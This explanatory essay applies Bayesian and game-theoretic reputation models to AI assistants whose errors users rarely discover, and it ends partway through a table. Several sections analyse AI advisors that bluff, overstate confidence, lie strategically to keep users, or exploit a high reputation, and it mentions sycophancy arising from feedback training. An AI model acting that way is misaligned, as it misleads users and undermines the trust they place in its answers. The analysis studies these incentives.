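# How an advisor's reputation changes when users discover some of its mistakes, with application to AI assistants

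## The situation and the concepts needed to analyse it

An advisor's reputation is how far its users think they can rely on its next answer, judging by its past ones. Economists have modelled such reputations since the 1980s, for sellers, news media and political advisers among others, and researchers now apply the same models to AI assistants. The difficulty in all these cases is that users discover only some of the wrong answers they receive.

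Suppose a person asks an AI assistant a hundred questions over a few months and acts on most of the answers. One answer cited a journal article to support a claim. Much later, a colleague asks for a copy, and the person finds that no such article exists. The other ninety-nine answers look the same as before, but the person now has to decide how much to trust them and whether to ask the assistant anything else.

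Such discoveries do happen. Nature (2026) described how Guillaume Cabanac, a researcher at the University of Toulouse, found an unfamiliar citation of his own work. The title resembled a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named a journal where he had never published it, and he immediately suspected that an AI tool had made it up. Fortune (2026) reported on an audit in *The Lancet* that covered nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found more than 4,000 fabricated references in nearly 3,000 of them. The papers' own authors had missed these references. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Not all of the references came from AI tools, though one of the auditors thinks the link is now strong.

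In game-theoretic terms, the *advisor* gives the answers and the *user* decides whether to act on them. The *state* is the fact that a question is about, which the user does not know when deciding. The *message* is what the advisor says about the state.

The *error rate*, e, is the share of the advisor's answers that are wrong. The *detection rate*, γ, is the probability that users discover that a wrong answer is wrong. Out of n answers, users should expect to discover about n × e × γ errors. One discovered error in a hundred answers therefore fits an error rate of 1% if users discover every error, or 20% if they discover only one in twenty.

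The symbol γ follows *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026), whose running example is an online seller of refurbished phones. Some hidden defects come to light through returns, bad reviews or warranty claims, while others go unnoticed or unreported by buyers. Users of AI assistants may be less able to detect mistakes than phone buyers are to detect defects. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which participants adjusted their reliance on an AI advisor only when the experimenters told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them as well as one that had always been right.

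### Reputation as a probability

Most formal models assume that advisors differ in some lasting trait that users cannot see, called the advisor's *type*. The trait may be competence or honesty. An advisor's *reputation* is the probability users currently assign to the advisor being a good type.

Other writers define reputation differently. *Wiser Together* (Jarczewski, 2025) defines epistemic reputation as the social standing that agents, groups or institutions have because of how their community perceives them as sources of knowledge. Jarczewski also takes up the philosopher Alvin Goldman's point that a novice has few ways to judge an expert, and that only the expert's track record is both fairly safe to rely on and available to the novice. For Arcaklioglu and Eksin, reputation is a public score, a moving average of recorded conduct like those online platforms post, and it implies nothing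 about a fixed type. Reputation as a probability is the most useful of these notions here, because an exact rule determines how it should change with the track record.

The rule is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds. If users think there is an 80% chance that an advisor is good and a 20% chance that it is poor, the odds are 4 to 1. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) gives the rule in this form:

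posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence under one type divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose that good weather forecasters are wrong about tomorrow's rain on 10% of days and poor ones on 30%, and that a town's residents start out 80% confident that their forecaster is good. One day the forecast is wrong. A good forecaster is a third as likely as a poor one to make a wrong forecast (0.1 divided by 0.3), so the odds that the forecaster is good fall from 4:1 to 4:3. The residents should now be about 57% confident.

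A correct forecast raises the odds that the forecaster is good, but by less than a mistake lowers them. Good forecasters are right on 90% of days and poor ones on 70%, so the likelihood ratio is 9 to 7. It takes five correct forecasts in a row to bring the town's confidence back above 80%. The asymmetry requires no grudge from the town, since correct forecasts are common from both types and are therefore weak evidence of which type it has.

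The forecaster is an easy case because everyone sees the next day's weather, so the detection rate is 1, and because the forecaster in the example has no reason to say anything other than what the charts show. Neither is true of the assistant in the invented article example.

### Mistakes, bluffs and lies

A wrong answer can have several causes that look the same to the user. Suppose the assistant named the article without expressing doubt. If it had grounds to be 95% sure that the article existed, the answer was an honest mistake, since an advisor that is rightly 95% sure is still wrong one time in twenty. If it had grounds to be only 40% sure, the answer was a *bluff*, a claim stated with more confidence than the advisor had. If it believed the article was fictitious but named it anyway because a satisfied user would come back, the answer was a lie told for gain. The phone seller who knows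 about the water damage and writes "excellent condition" is the clearest example.

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) defines lying and deception precisely. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, whatever its effect on the listener. A message is deceptive if it leaves the listener's beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have. Either can occur without the other. For example, letters of recommendation overstate the merits of candidates, but if every reader discounts them correctly, the letters deceive nobody even though they contain lies.

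Sobel defines a bluff broadly, as any deceptive act that the sender would not choose if the receiver knew the state, such as a large bet on a poor hand at poker. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) uses the narrower sense of overstated confidence. In its model, an AI agent reports how confident it is about a task, and a user then decides whether to hand the task over to the agent. The narrower sense fits advice better, because an advisor's usual fault is presenting a guess as knowledge.

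A bluff can turn out to be right. If the assistant is 40% sure that the article exists, then two times in five it does, and the user sees a confident, correct answer. So a list of discovered errors misses many bluffs, and it includes honest mistakes that more candour would not have prevented.

The opposite fault is to *hedge*, which means to state less confidence than the advisor has, or to give an answer too vague for anyone to find it wrong. By Sobel's definitions, a true but vague answer can still deceive if the advisor could have been more exact. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, rules out both faults by saying that the model should avoid conveying "more or less confidence than it actually has". It also counts deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

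These distinctions matter because an advisor has separate reputations for competence and honesty. An honest mistake is evidence about its competence, while a lie or a bluff is evidence about its honesty. A user who cannot tell which has occurred has to revise both opinions at once.

The right response also differs. An honest advisor of middling competence is still useful, because it says when it is unsure and so the user knows what to check. A competent but dishonest advisor may be right more often, but its confidence is weak evidence that it is right on questions where it gains from being believed.

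Much of the theory deals with reputation for one trait at a time. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) mentions separate models of senders who want to seem unbiased, honest or good at making decisions. Arghal and colleagues combine two traits in an agent that has either high or low ability and is either honest or strategic. A strategic agent reports whatever earns the most fees. One observation can then raise one reputation and lower the other. For example, if strategic agents always claim high confidence, an agent that admits it will probably fail at a task reveals that it is honest. The admission also lowers its reputation for ability, because more able agents face such tasks less often.

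### Why messages that cost nothing can still inform

Giving an answer in a confident tone takes the assistant no extra effort, and the user cannot prove the answer right or wrong on receiving it. Such messages are *cheap talk*, a subject that goes back to *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that cheap talk is the right starting model for language models. The main alternative assumes that the sender commits to a reporting policy before it learns the state. A language model usually answers after it has seen the input, and it cannot bind itself to a policy that outsiders could verify. A developer can publish rules for its model, but a user asking about a journal article cannot check whether a given answer followed them.

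Reputation constrains what an advisor says, because users who catch it in a mistake or a lie may stop listening. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models users who are unsure of an advisor's motives. It shows that the advisor can benefit from building credibility by supplying accurate and valuable information, and describes when the advisor benefits from exploiting that credibility.

This makes the inference harder than it was with the weather forecaster, because what users should conclude from an error depends on how the advisor behaves, and a strategic advisor's behaviour depends on what users will conclude. Game theorists handle this circularity by looking for an *equilibrium*, a combination of behaviour and beliefs in which no party gains by acting differently and the beliefs are consistent with the behaviour.

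Arghal and colleagues give an example of beliefs that fail this test. Suppose users are sure that the agent always reports its confidence truthfully. When it claims high confidence and then fails, they attribute the failure to bad luck and do not change their opinion of the agent. A strategic agent can therefore gain by claiming high confidence on tasks it expects to fail, so the users' trust does not fit its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues prove that fully truthful reporting is never an equilibrium in the two-period version of their game.

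Complete disbelief, however, passes the test. Every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium, called babbling, in which the receiver ignores all messages and the sender, knowing this, has no reason to make them informative. Both may be worse off than with informative messages, but neither can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

### Where an AI assistant fits the advisor's role

An AI assistant fits much of this description. It repeatedly answers questions whose answers the user does not know, and many of its errors stay hidden. *Claude's Constitution* uses the language of game theory, saying that because Claude talks with so many people, it is in "an unusually repeated game", in which a lie that seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in later ones.

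AI assistants also differ from human advisors in how many users they have. A human advisor may choose words for one client, whereas an assistant answers millions of people, many of whom ask nearly the same thing. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine a thousand users sending a given message, since its responses are "more like policies than individual choices". Arghal and colleagues note that the single user in their model is equivalent to a large population, provided that its members share the same public information. This condition is demanding for assistants, because the person who discovers the invented article may tell only a colleague or two, leaving everyone else's opinion of the assistant unchanged.

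In *The Confidence Game*, the agent's honesty and ability are fixed from one period to the next, so evidence about them accumulates. AI developers also replace their models with new versions, sometimes within months, and a new version may make fewer errors or different ones. A mistake by last year's model is evidence about this year's only to the extent that the two share training methods, data and a developer with the same priorities. Any honesty or ability that lasts across versions therefore belongs more to the developer than to any one model.

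The developer also bears the loss when trust falls. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and listed "reputational harm" among the possible results (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). A human advisor both picks the words and loses the client, whereas an assistant picks the words and its developer bears the loss. Something therefore has to connect the developer's loss to the assistant's choice of words.

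A model has no fees to lose and no career to protect, so the chance of discovery affects its answers only if its developer has trained it, or someone has prompted it, in a way that passes on the incentive to protect a reputation. This can happen without anyone intending it. Arghal and colleagues point out that developers commonly tune models on human feedback, and that earlier studies found manipulative and sycophantic behaviour as a result. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* models AI tools as seeking the user's approval, rather than as being for or against the user. Immediate approval differs from a good reputation, because a user may approve of an answer and discover only months later that it contains an invented reference. A model trained on such approval could therefore bluff freely even where its developer would lose a great deal from discovery.

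The person with the invented article faces a problem of inference: how far to lower their trust in the other ninety-nine answers, and whether it should ever fall to nothing. They may also face a problem of strategy, because the chance of discovery can change what an advisor says. It may bluff less, or it may hedge and stay silent. A further question is how much of the theory applies to the AI assistants that people now use, whose makers have reputations to protect but whose answers come from training.

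## How far one discovered error should lower trust

Suppose for now that the assistant gives whatever answer it arrives at, without considering its reputation. A discovered error is then evidence only about its competence, and Bayes' rule determines exactly how far trust should fall.

Take a user who thinks that a good assistant gets 2% of its answers wrong and a poor one 20%, and who is 90% sure of having a good one. Before any error comes to light, the user should expect 3.8% of answers to be wrong (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%). Then one answer turns out to be wrong. A good assistant is a tenth as likely as a poor one to make an error, so:

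posterior odds = 9:1 × 1/10 = 0.9:1

Odds of 0.9 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 47%. The chance that the next answer is wrong is now 0.47 × 2% + 0.53 × 20%, or about 11.5%. The assistant's reputation has fallen by almost half, and the user should expect three times as many errors as before, but the next answer still has a better than 88% chance of being right.

*Calibrated discounting* means lowering trust by the amount Bayes' rule gives. *Total distrust* means ignoring everything the advisor says after users discover an error, and nothing in this example supports it.

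The calculation leaves out the detection rate, γ. If errors by good and poor assistants are equally easy to discover, γ multiplies both the 2% and the 20% and cancels out. It does affect what the user can conclude from answers in which no error has been found.

A second discovered error would lower the reputation to 8% and raise the expected error rate to 18.5%. A third would take the reputation below 1%. The expected error rate can never pass 20%, because the user has assumed that a poor assistant is wrong 20% of the time. A user who thinks that worse assistants exist would need to add another type to the calculation.

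How far trust should fall also depends on the user's starting belief. Someone who began 99% sure that the assistant was good would still be 91% sure after one error, and would raise the expected error rate only from 2.2% to 3.7%. The difference in error rates between good and poor assistants matters too. If poor assistants erred in only 4% of answers, one error would lower a reputation of 90% to 82% and would hardly change the expected error rate. Different starting beliefs may be one reason why participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reacted so differently to false statements made up by language models: 49% said their trust had not changed, and 31% said they had lost much of it.

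### When one error justifies total distrust

Ignoring an advisor altogether makes sense only if no answer it could give would change what the user does. A single error can have this effect if a good advisor would never make it. The likelihood ratio is then zero, which makes the posterior odds zero whatever the prior odds were, so even a user who was 99.9% sure the advisor was good has to conclude that it is not.

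For example, if a pocket calculator shows 54 for 7 × 8, it must be broken, because no working calculator makes that error. The user should then ignore its other results as well, because a broken calculator may get any sum wrong. This second reason is needed because a likelihood ratio of zero establishes only that the advisor is not good. With the error rates of 2% and 20% used earlier, a user who is certain that the assistant is poor still expects it to be right 80% of the time.

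Few errors by AI assistants are as clear as a calculator's. Even invented references can be hard to tell from human mistakes. Researchers told Nature that AI tools commonly build them from fragments of genuine publications, and that human and machine errors often overlap. If a reference has the wrong journal name, an AI tool may have invented it or a careful author may have miscopied it.

The user may also be wrong that the assistant made an error. Suppose that good assistants never invent an article, that poor ones do so in 10% of their citations, and that a colleague searching for a cited article misses a real one 2% of the time. The search will then fail 2% of the time if the assistant is good and about 12% of the time if it is poor. A user who was 90% sure the assistant was good should still be about 60% sure after a failed search. If the search never missed a real article, that figure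 would be zero. It is therefore worth asking the journal whether it published the article before giving up on the assistant.

Total distrust can also be right for an advisor that remains fairly accurate, if the decision requires more accuracy than the advisor still has.

### How the stakes set the accuracy a user needs

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) models a person who decides whether to invest in a project. Investing costs between 0 and 1, and a successful project pays 1, so the person should invest if the probability of success is at least as high as the cost. The same reasoning applies to advice. If acting on a right answer gains G and acting on a wrong one loses L, the user should act when the probability that the answer is right exceeds L / (G + L).

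Suppose the user in the main example wants the assistant to name an article that supports a claim, and a correct reference saves 30 minutes of searching. If the user only wants something to read, a wrong reference wastes ten minutes, so the required accuracy is 10 / (30 + 10), or 25%. If the reference is going into a published paper, a wrong one leads to ten hours of corrections, so the required accuracy is 600 / (30 + 600), or about 95%.

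Before the error, the user could expect the assistant to be right 96.2% of the time, which was enough for both tasks. Afterwards, the user can expect it to be right 88.5% of the time. Using the assistant to find something to read still saves about 25 minutes per reference on average, but using it unchecked for the paper would now lose about 42 minutes per reference. The same estimate of the assistant's accuracy therefore supports continuing to use it to find reading but no longer using it unchecked for the paper.

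For private reading, this assistant would remain useful no matter how many errors the user found, since 80% accuracy is well above the 25% needed. For the paper, the user has to be about 85% sure that the assistant is good. A user who starts at 47% gets there after checking nine answers in a row and finding them all correct. If a task requires more than 98% accuracy, the user can't rely on unchecked answers, however good the assistant's reputation. Some people seem to reason this way. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 11% of participants said that they consciously adapt their trust to the situation, for example when making significant decisions.

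These thresholds assume that the user knows how often good and poor assistants err. Byun and Wilder mainly consider people who do not know how good an AI's predictions are and want a guarantee that using them will do no worse than relying on their own judgement. They prove that this guarantee is available if the predictions have at least a minimum correlation with the truth and the AI's errors do not tend to go in the same direction as the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI must be more informative, or the person's judgement noisier, in proportion to the correlation.

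In the forecasting and social science data that Byun and Wilder examined, the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. So a cautious user who cannot tell how good an assistant is may have reason to ignore it even when it is informative.

### Which other answers an error casts doubt on

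So far we have assumed that the assistant has the same error rate on every question. In practice, an error can be strong evidence about some of an advisor's other answers and weak evidence about the rest, depending on what caused the error.

An assistant might write 1987 instead of 1978. If good and poor assistants transpose digits about equally often, the likelihood ratio for this error is close to 1, so the user should correct the date but lower their trust in the assistant very little.

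An invented article is different, because it probably comes from a way of working that the assistant may have used many times. Suppose the user thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant looks its references up, with 1% of them wrong, and a 10% chance that it writes them from memory, with 30% wrong. One invented article lowers the probability that it looks them up from 90% to 23%. The expected share of bad references rises from 3.9% to about 23% across all the references the assistant has given, including those that looked fine. The invented article is only weak evidence about the assistant's translations or arithmetic. The person with ninety-nine other answers should therefore start by picking out the ones that contain references.

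The preprint platform arXiv applies similar reasoning to human authors. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that arXiv will ban authors for a year if a submission contains incontrovertible evidence that they did not check what a language model wrote. Such evidence includes invented references and remarks from the model left in the text. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, said that it "means we can't trust anything in the paper".

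Dietterich's inference is strongest for passages that a model wrote. Authors who look up every reference will notice if one does not exist, so a nonexistent reference is very strong evidence that they did not check, and errors could have entered any passage the model wrote. The inference is weaker for passages that the authors wrote themselves and for proofs that readers can verify. The rule addresses the failure to check, since after the ban authors must have new work accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before they post it, which means that somebody else has looked at it. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that the rule does not forbid AI tools and holds authors responsible for whatever the tools produce. Some scholars told Times Higher Education that a year is too harsh for a first offence, but that objection concerns the penalty and does not weaken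 the inference.

Competence can also differ between subjects. Suppose a user asks an assistant about both chemistry and history. In each subject a good assistant errs in 2% of answers and a poor one in 20%, and the user is 90% sure that the assistant is good at chemistry and 90% sure that it is good at history. The user then discovers one error in chemistry. The probability that the assistant is good at chemistry falls to 47%, as before. The effect on history depends on how closely competence in the two subjects goes together:

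| Link between the two subjects | Probability of being good at history | Expected error rate in history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.8% |
| Partial: 60% of assistants that are poor at chemistry are also poor at history | 66% | 8.1% |
| Complete | 47% | 11.5% |

The middle row combines two possibilities. There is a 47% chance that the assistant is good at chemistry after all, in which case it has a 96% chance of being good at history. There is a 53% chance that it is poor at chemistry, in which case its chance of being good at history is 40%. The weighted average is 66%.

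How far one error should lower trust depends on its cause. An assistant that gets a chemistry question wrong because it learned too little chemistry may still know plenty of history, but one that gets it wrong because it answers whether or not it knows will do the same with history questions.

### "False in one thing, false in everything"

Judges have long faced the same problem with witnesses. The Latin maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything") makes total distrust a legal rule. Harris, an American appeals judge, traced it to the common-law rule barring convicted felons from testifying. Perjury was a felony, so jurors who found that a witness had committed perjury in front of them had to disregard all of that witness's testimony.

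Justice Joseph Story of the US Supreme Court made the strongest case for the maxim in 1822, in a passage later quoted by Judge George Latimer of the US Court of Military Appeals. Story was referring to witnesses who give false testimony about things they cannot be mistaken about, such as the country of their birth or whether they sailed on a particular ship. Such a falsehood is extremely hard to explain as anything but deliberate. Story asked what ground for belief could remain once a witness had shown so little regard for the difference between truth and falsehood.

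Story's argument meets both conditions that the calculator met. An honest witness almost never makes this kind of error, so the likelihood ratio is close to zero. The cause, a willingness to lie under oath, could also affect anything else the witness has a motive to misstate. A criminal court has a further reason for distrust, since it needs a very high probability of guilt to convict. If the prosecution has only this witness's word, the witness's remaining accuracy is unlikely to be enough. Some judges added a moral argument, as in *The Betsy*, an 1815 shipping case that describes the maxim as one of "sound morals". That argument is a reason to punish a liar, but it provides no further evidence about the rest of the testimony.

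John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of the law of evidence, thought the maxim worthless. In a passage quoted by Latimer, he argued that one form of it contains some truth, but only what everyone already knows, and that its other forms are false about how people behave. He also thought it unnecessary, because jurors are free to disbelieve a witness anyway. He found it harmful in practice because people often misunderstood its force and lawyers used it to obtain new trials over trivial points.

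Wigmore also held that the maxim applies only to conscious falsehoods. Slater, writing for the Supreme Court of Oregon, quoted his reasoning that a person may err in memory, observation or skill on one point and still be competent on others, whereas a person who deliberately misstates something is likely to do it again. The court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had told the jury that a mistaken witness counts as a false one. On this reading, the maxim has little bearing on an assistant that is merely fallible.

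In a more recent case, an immigration judge drew the inference too readily. Richard Posner (2007), in *Kadia, Henry A. v. Mukasey, Michael*, reviewed the claim of an asylum seeker from Cameroon whom the immigration judge had disbelieved. The man had given 8 January as the date of an arrest in his testimony and 28 January in his written statement, more than four years after the event. His statement and a supporting affidavit both contained "die heart" for "diehard", and the immigration judge took the shared misspelling as a sign that he had forged the affidavit. Posner found that the spelling is a common variant in Cameroon, which explained why it appeared in both documents.

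Posner also objected that the immigration judge had thought it didn't matter whether the man had exaggerated his story or made it all up. If the man had been arrested three times and not six, he might still have good reason to fear persecution. Testimony can lose much of its credibility and still establish the one fact that the decision depends on. Posner called the maxim discredited and sent the case back for a new hearing. He accepted, though, that some slips show that a witness is a liar or has a completely unreliable memory.

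American courts now mostly let jurors decide whether one falsehood discredits the rest of a witness's testimony. The Ninth Circuit's *1.14 Credibility of Witnesses*, a model instruction for federal trials last updated in August 2026, reminds jurors that people often forget things or make mistakes. If jurors decide that a witness deliberately testified untruthfully about something important, they "may choose not to believe anything that witness said", but they may also accept the part they think is true. New Jersey Courts' *False in One* (1998) gives jurors the same choice and tells judges not to use the words "false in one, false in all". A New York text, *Proposed jury instruction for credibility of witnesses* (2024), keeps the Latin version of that phrase in a heading, but the instruction below it is similarly permissive.

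California has used stronger language. Under *CALCRIM No. 226. Witnesses*, jurors who find that a witness deliberately lied about something significant "should consider not believing anything that witness says". Another California instruction, which the legal research company Alexi reproduces from a 2000 state Supreme Court decision, let jurors reject all of such a witness's testimony unless they believed from all the evidence that "the probability of truth" favoured the rest. This instruction comes closest of all these wordings to calibrated discounting, because it requires jurors to weigh the witness's remaining statements against the other evidence.

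*Parsons v. Huff*, an older American case, objects that a fixed rule such as "false in one thing, false in everything" settles whether testimony is trustworthy before anyone has heard it. The maxim survives in some immigration cases, which judges decide without a jury. In *Li v. Holder*, Bea (2013) held for a divided Ninth Circuit panel that immigration judges may use it when they find material inconsistencies in an applicant's testimony.

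### Forgetting the error when the subject changes

People can also make the opposite mistake and carry too little distrust from one subject to the next. In *Why Speculate*, a speech about the news media, the novelist Michael Crichton (2002) called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it. A reader finds many errors in a newspaper article on a subject they know well, sometimes with cause and effect reversed. The reader then turns to the foreign news and believes it as if the rest of the paper were more accurate. Crichton contrasted this with *falsus in uno*, and said that in ordinary life people soon discount everything said by someone who consistently exaggerates or lies.

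Crichton offered the effect as an observation and said at the start of the speech that he would give no factual support for his views. Still, his reasoning is sound up to a point. Readers can find errors only in subjects they know, so those subjects are their best sample of how the newspaper works. If the errors come from haste or from reporters writing about things they don't understand, the foreign pages probably have errors too, but if they come from one weak film critic, the foreign pages may be fine.

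Crichton went further and concluded that the rest of the newspaper is almost certainly not worth reading. That would follow only if errors on one subject strongly predicted errors on others and the reader needed more accuracy than the newspaper could still offer. Someone who reads the foreign news out of general interest needs less accuracy than someone about to invest money based on it.

The two-subject example shows how forgetting an error can hurt the user. Suppose competence in chemistry and history is partly linked, and a user who has discovered the error in chemistry asks the assistant for a history reference for a published paper. If the user forgets the error, they expect 96.2% accuracy, above the 95% the task requires, and expect to save about six minutes per reference by not checking. The correct estimate is 91.9%, and at that accuracy skipping the check loses the user about 21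 minutes per reference on average.

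## When the advisor may be dishonest: distrust as inference and as punishment

The calculations so far assumed that the assistant reports what it believes. If an advisor can gain by misleading its users, a wrong answer is evidence about its honesty as well as its competence. Users may also have a reason to stop listening after an error regardless of what they infer from it, because an advisor that expects to lose its users after an error has more reason to avoid one.

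### Friends and enemies

In Sobel's 1985 model of credibility, distrust is an inference. The advisor is either a friend, who wants what the user wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. It knows the state exactly and sends the user a message about it. The user acts, then learns the truth, and the two move on to another decision, which may matter more or less than the last. A friend always tells the truth, so a single lie proves that the advisor is an enemy and ends its credibility. The likelihood ratio is zero, as it was for the pocket calculator.

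An enemy can therefore profit from a lie only once, and has to choose when. In an example with two decisions, the first is worth 1 to the user and the second is worth 3. The user gains that amount by acting on a true answer, loses it by acting on a false one, and gains nothing by ignoring the answer. An enemy gains whatever the user loses. The user starts out 60% sure that the advisor is a friend.

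An enemy will lie on the second decision because nothing comes after it. The user knows this but acts on the answer anyway, because it is still more likely to be true than false. If the enemy lies on the first decision, it gains 1, but the user finds it out and it gains nothing more. If it tells the truth, it loses 1 and later gains 3, which leaves it 2 ahead. It therefore tells the truth on the first decision and lies on the second. If both decisions were worth 1, it would lie immediately. Telling the truth first is better for the enemy only if the second decision matters more than twice as much as the first.

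In this example, an enemy would also have answered truthfully at first, so the true answer is no evidence that the advisor is a friend, and the user's confidence stays at 60%. Suppose instead that the user starts only 40% sure that the advisor is a friend, and so would ignore the second answer unless the first one improved the advisor's reputation. If enemies always told the truth at first, a true answer would not improve that reputation, so an enemy would do better to lie at once. If enemies always lied at first, a true answer would prove that the advisor was a friend, so an enemy would do better to tell the truth.

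In equilibrium, the enemy lies about the first decision one time in three. A true answer then raises the user's confidence from 40% to 50%. At 50%, the user neither gains nor loses on average by acting on the second answer, and does so two times in three. The enemy expects to gain 1 in total whether or not it lies about the first decision, so it has no reason to change its behaviour.

An advisor's record on small questions can thus be a poor guide to whether it will answer a large one truthfully. Still, the user gets true answers while an enemy is building credibility, and Sobel saw this as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts.

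### When a lie can pass for a mistake

*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Bénabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to advisors whose information is unreliable. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) describes the advisor as a financial journalist who receives imperfect information about an asset in each period. The journalist is either compulsively honest or willing to misinform the market to trade at a profit. Since an honest journalist is sometimes wrong, a false report doesn't prove dishonesty.

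Suppose the journalist's information is right 90% of the time. An honest journalist is then wrong in 10% of reports. A dishonest one who reverses half of the reports is wrong in 50% of them. Readers who were 80% sure of the journalist's honesty see one report turn out wrong:

posterior odds = 4:1 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.8:1

Their confidence falls to 44%. Each correct report multiplies the odds by 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5), so three in a row bring it back to 82%, and a dishonest journalist can then exploit it again. The rate of one lie in two is only for illustration, since in the model's equilibrium the rate depends on the journalist's current reputation. Bénabou and Laroque found that insiders can manipulate a market repeatedly "without ever being fully found out", and concluded that limits on insiders' trading may be needed where truthfulness is hard to verify.

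The two results differ because of one assumption about how much the advisor knows. Sobel's advisor knows the state, so an honest advisor is never wrong, while Bénabou and Laroque's advisor has noisy information, so an honest one sometimes is. The detection rate doesn't explain the difference, because users in both models eventually learn the truth about every answer.

Most errors by AI assistants are like the journalist's, since an honest assistant would also make some errors. Sobel's result applies at most to statements that an honest assistant could hardly get wrong, just as Justice Story's witnesses could hardly be mistaken about the country of their birth.

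An advisor that knows the state perfectly can also keep some of its reputation after a lie if the type that users trust sometimes lies too. In one example of the model that Mathevet and colleagues study, a health agency knows whether the risk of infection is high and wants the public to take precautions either way. The public takes precautions only if it thinks the risk is probably high. The trusted type of agency always warns when the risk is high but sometimes also warns when it is low, so a false warning damages the agency's reputation without destroying it.

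They computed the equilibria that are best for the agency. When its reputation is very high, a strategic agency issues warnings whatever the risk, and the public still complies. At lower reputations it mixes honest and false reports, and with rare exceptions it is less honest the better its reputation. They call the behaviour at very high reputations "cashing in", and cite Toyota's safety recalls and Volkswagen's emissions scandal as anecdotal evidence that firms relax their standards after their popularity peaks.

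Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, reaches a related result for senders who differ only in how much they dislike lying. In the equilibria Pei constructs, even the sender who dislikes lying most sometimes lies, which allows the other senders to exploit their reputations and later rebuild them.

### Why reputations fade

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) shows that, under fairly general conditions, an advisor can't mislead users forever, even if it can rebuild its reputation. In the paper's model, one long-lived player meets a succession of partners who each play once. The player is either committed to always acting in the same way or free to do whatever benefits it most. In the case of advice, the committed type is always honest and the other type is strategic. Users see only noisy evidence of the advisor's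 conduct. If the advisor is strategic, the probability users assign to it being the honest type goes to zero in the long run.

As in *The Confidence Game*, a strategic advisor must bluff some of the time. If it always behaved like an honest advisor, discovered errors would not change its reputation, so it would gain by bluffing. Each bluff has little effect on what confident users think, but over many answers users discover more errors than an honest advisor would make, and they eventually work out which type of advisor they have.

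The proof requires that any evidence can follow any conduct, so an honest advisor sometimes looks dishonest and a bluff sometimes goes unnoticed. Over a long period, though, users must be able to tell honest from dishonest conduct by how often each kind of evidence appears. Users must also have a single best response to an honest advisor, and a strategic advisor who met users responding that way only once must prefer not to be honest. This last condition matters because an advisor with nothing to gain from bluffing can keep its good reputation indefinitely.

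A low detection rate meets these conditions if it is above zero, so it delays the loss of reputation but doesn't prevent it. Suppose honest advisors are wrong 2% of the time, and a strategic advisor's bluffs raise its error rate to 4%. If users begin 90% sure that the strategic advisor is honest and discover half of its errors, they need roughly 1,100 answers to become 90% sure that it is not. If they discover one in twenty, they need roughly 11,000.

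The result no longer holds with perfect observation. If users recognized every bluff, one bluff would reveal the advisor's type, and the advisor could lose all future trust. That threat could keep a strategic advisor honest forever.

Cripps and colleagues also explain how their result fits with an earlier one by the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, who showed that a patient enough player can earn, on average, almost as much as if it could bind itself to the committed type's behaviour. The two results are compatible because that average is calculated at the start of the relationship, when the player's reputation is intact, and a patient player can earn a great deal before losing it.

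Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation can last only if something keeps renewing users' uncertainty about the advisor's type, for example if the type changes from time to time. New versions of AI models might have this effect. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), by the same three economists, extends the analysis to players who cannot observe what others think of them. AI developers are partly in this position, because a user who has lost trust may never tell them.

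### Total distrust as a deterrent

Once users are confident in an advisor, then, one more error hardly changes their opinion, so fear of losing their confidence does little to discourage bluffing. Users could instead try to discourage it by adopting a rule of leaving permanently after any error they discover, whatever they think caused it.

Let v be what each answer is worth to the advisor, and d its *discount factor*, the value today of receiving 1 at the next answer. A discount factor of 0.99 means that the advisor values each answer 1% less than the one before it, either from impatience or because the user might leave for unrelated reasons. An honest advisor keeps its user after a given answer with probability 1 − γe. The value of the relationship, W, is the value of the present answer plus the discounted value of a relationship that may continue:

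W = v + d(1 − γe)W, which gives W = v / (1 − d(1 − γe))

Now suppose that a bluff gains the advisor g at once and adds D to the probability that the answer is wrong. It adds γD to the probability that the user discovers an error and leaves. Leaving would cost the advisor the rest of the relationship, worth dW today. A bluff therefore does not pay if:

g ≤ d × γ × D × W

The table uses v = 1, d = 0.99, e = 0.02 and D = 0.5, so a bluff raises the chance of a wrong answer from 2% to 52%.

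| Detection rate (γ) | Value of an honest relationship (W) | Largest gain from a bluff that the threat deters | Average number of answers before users leave an honest advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.3 | 12.4 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 91.0 | 2.25 | 1,000 |
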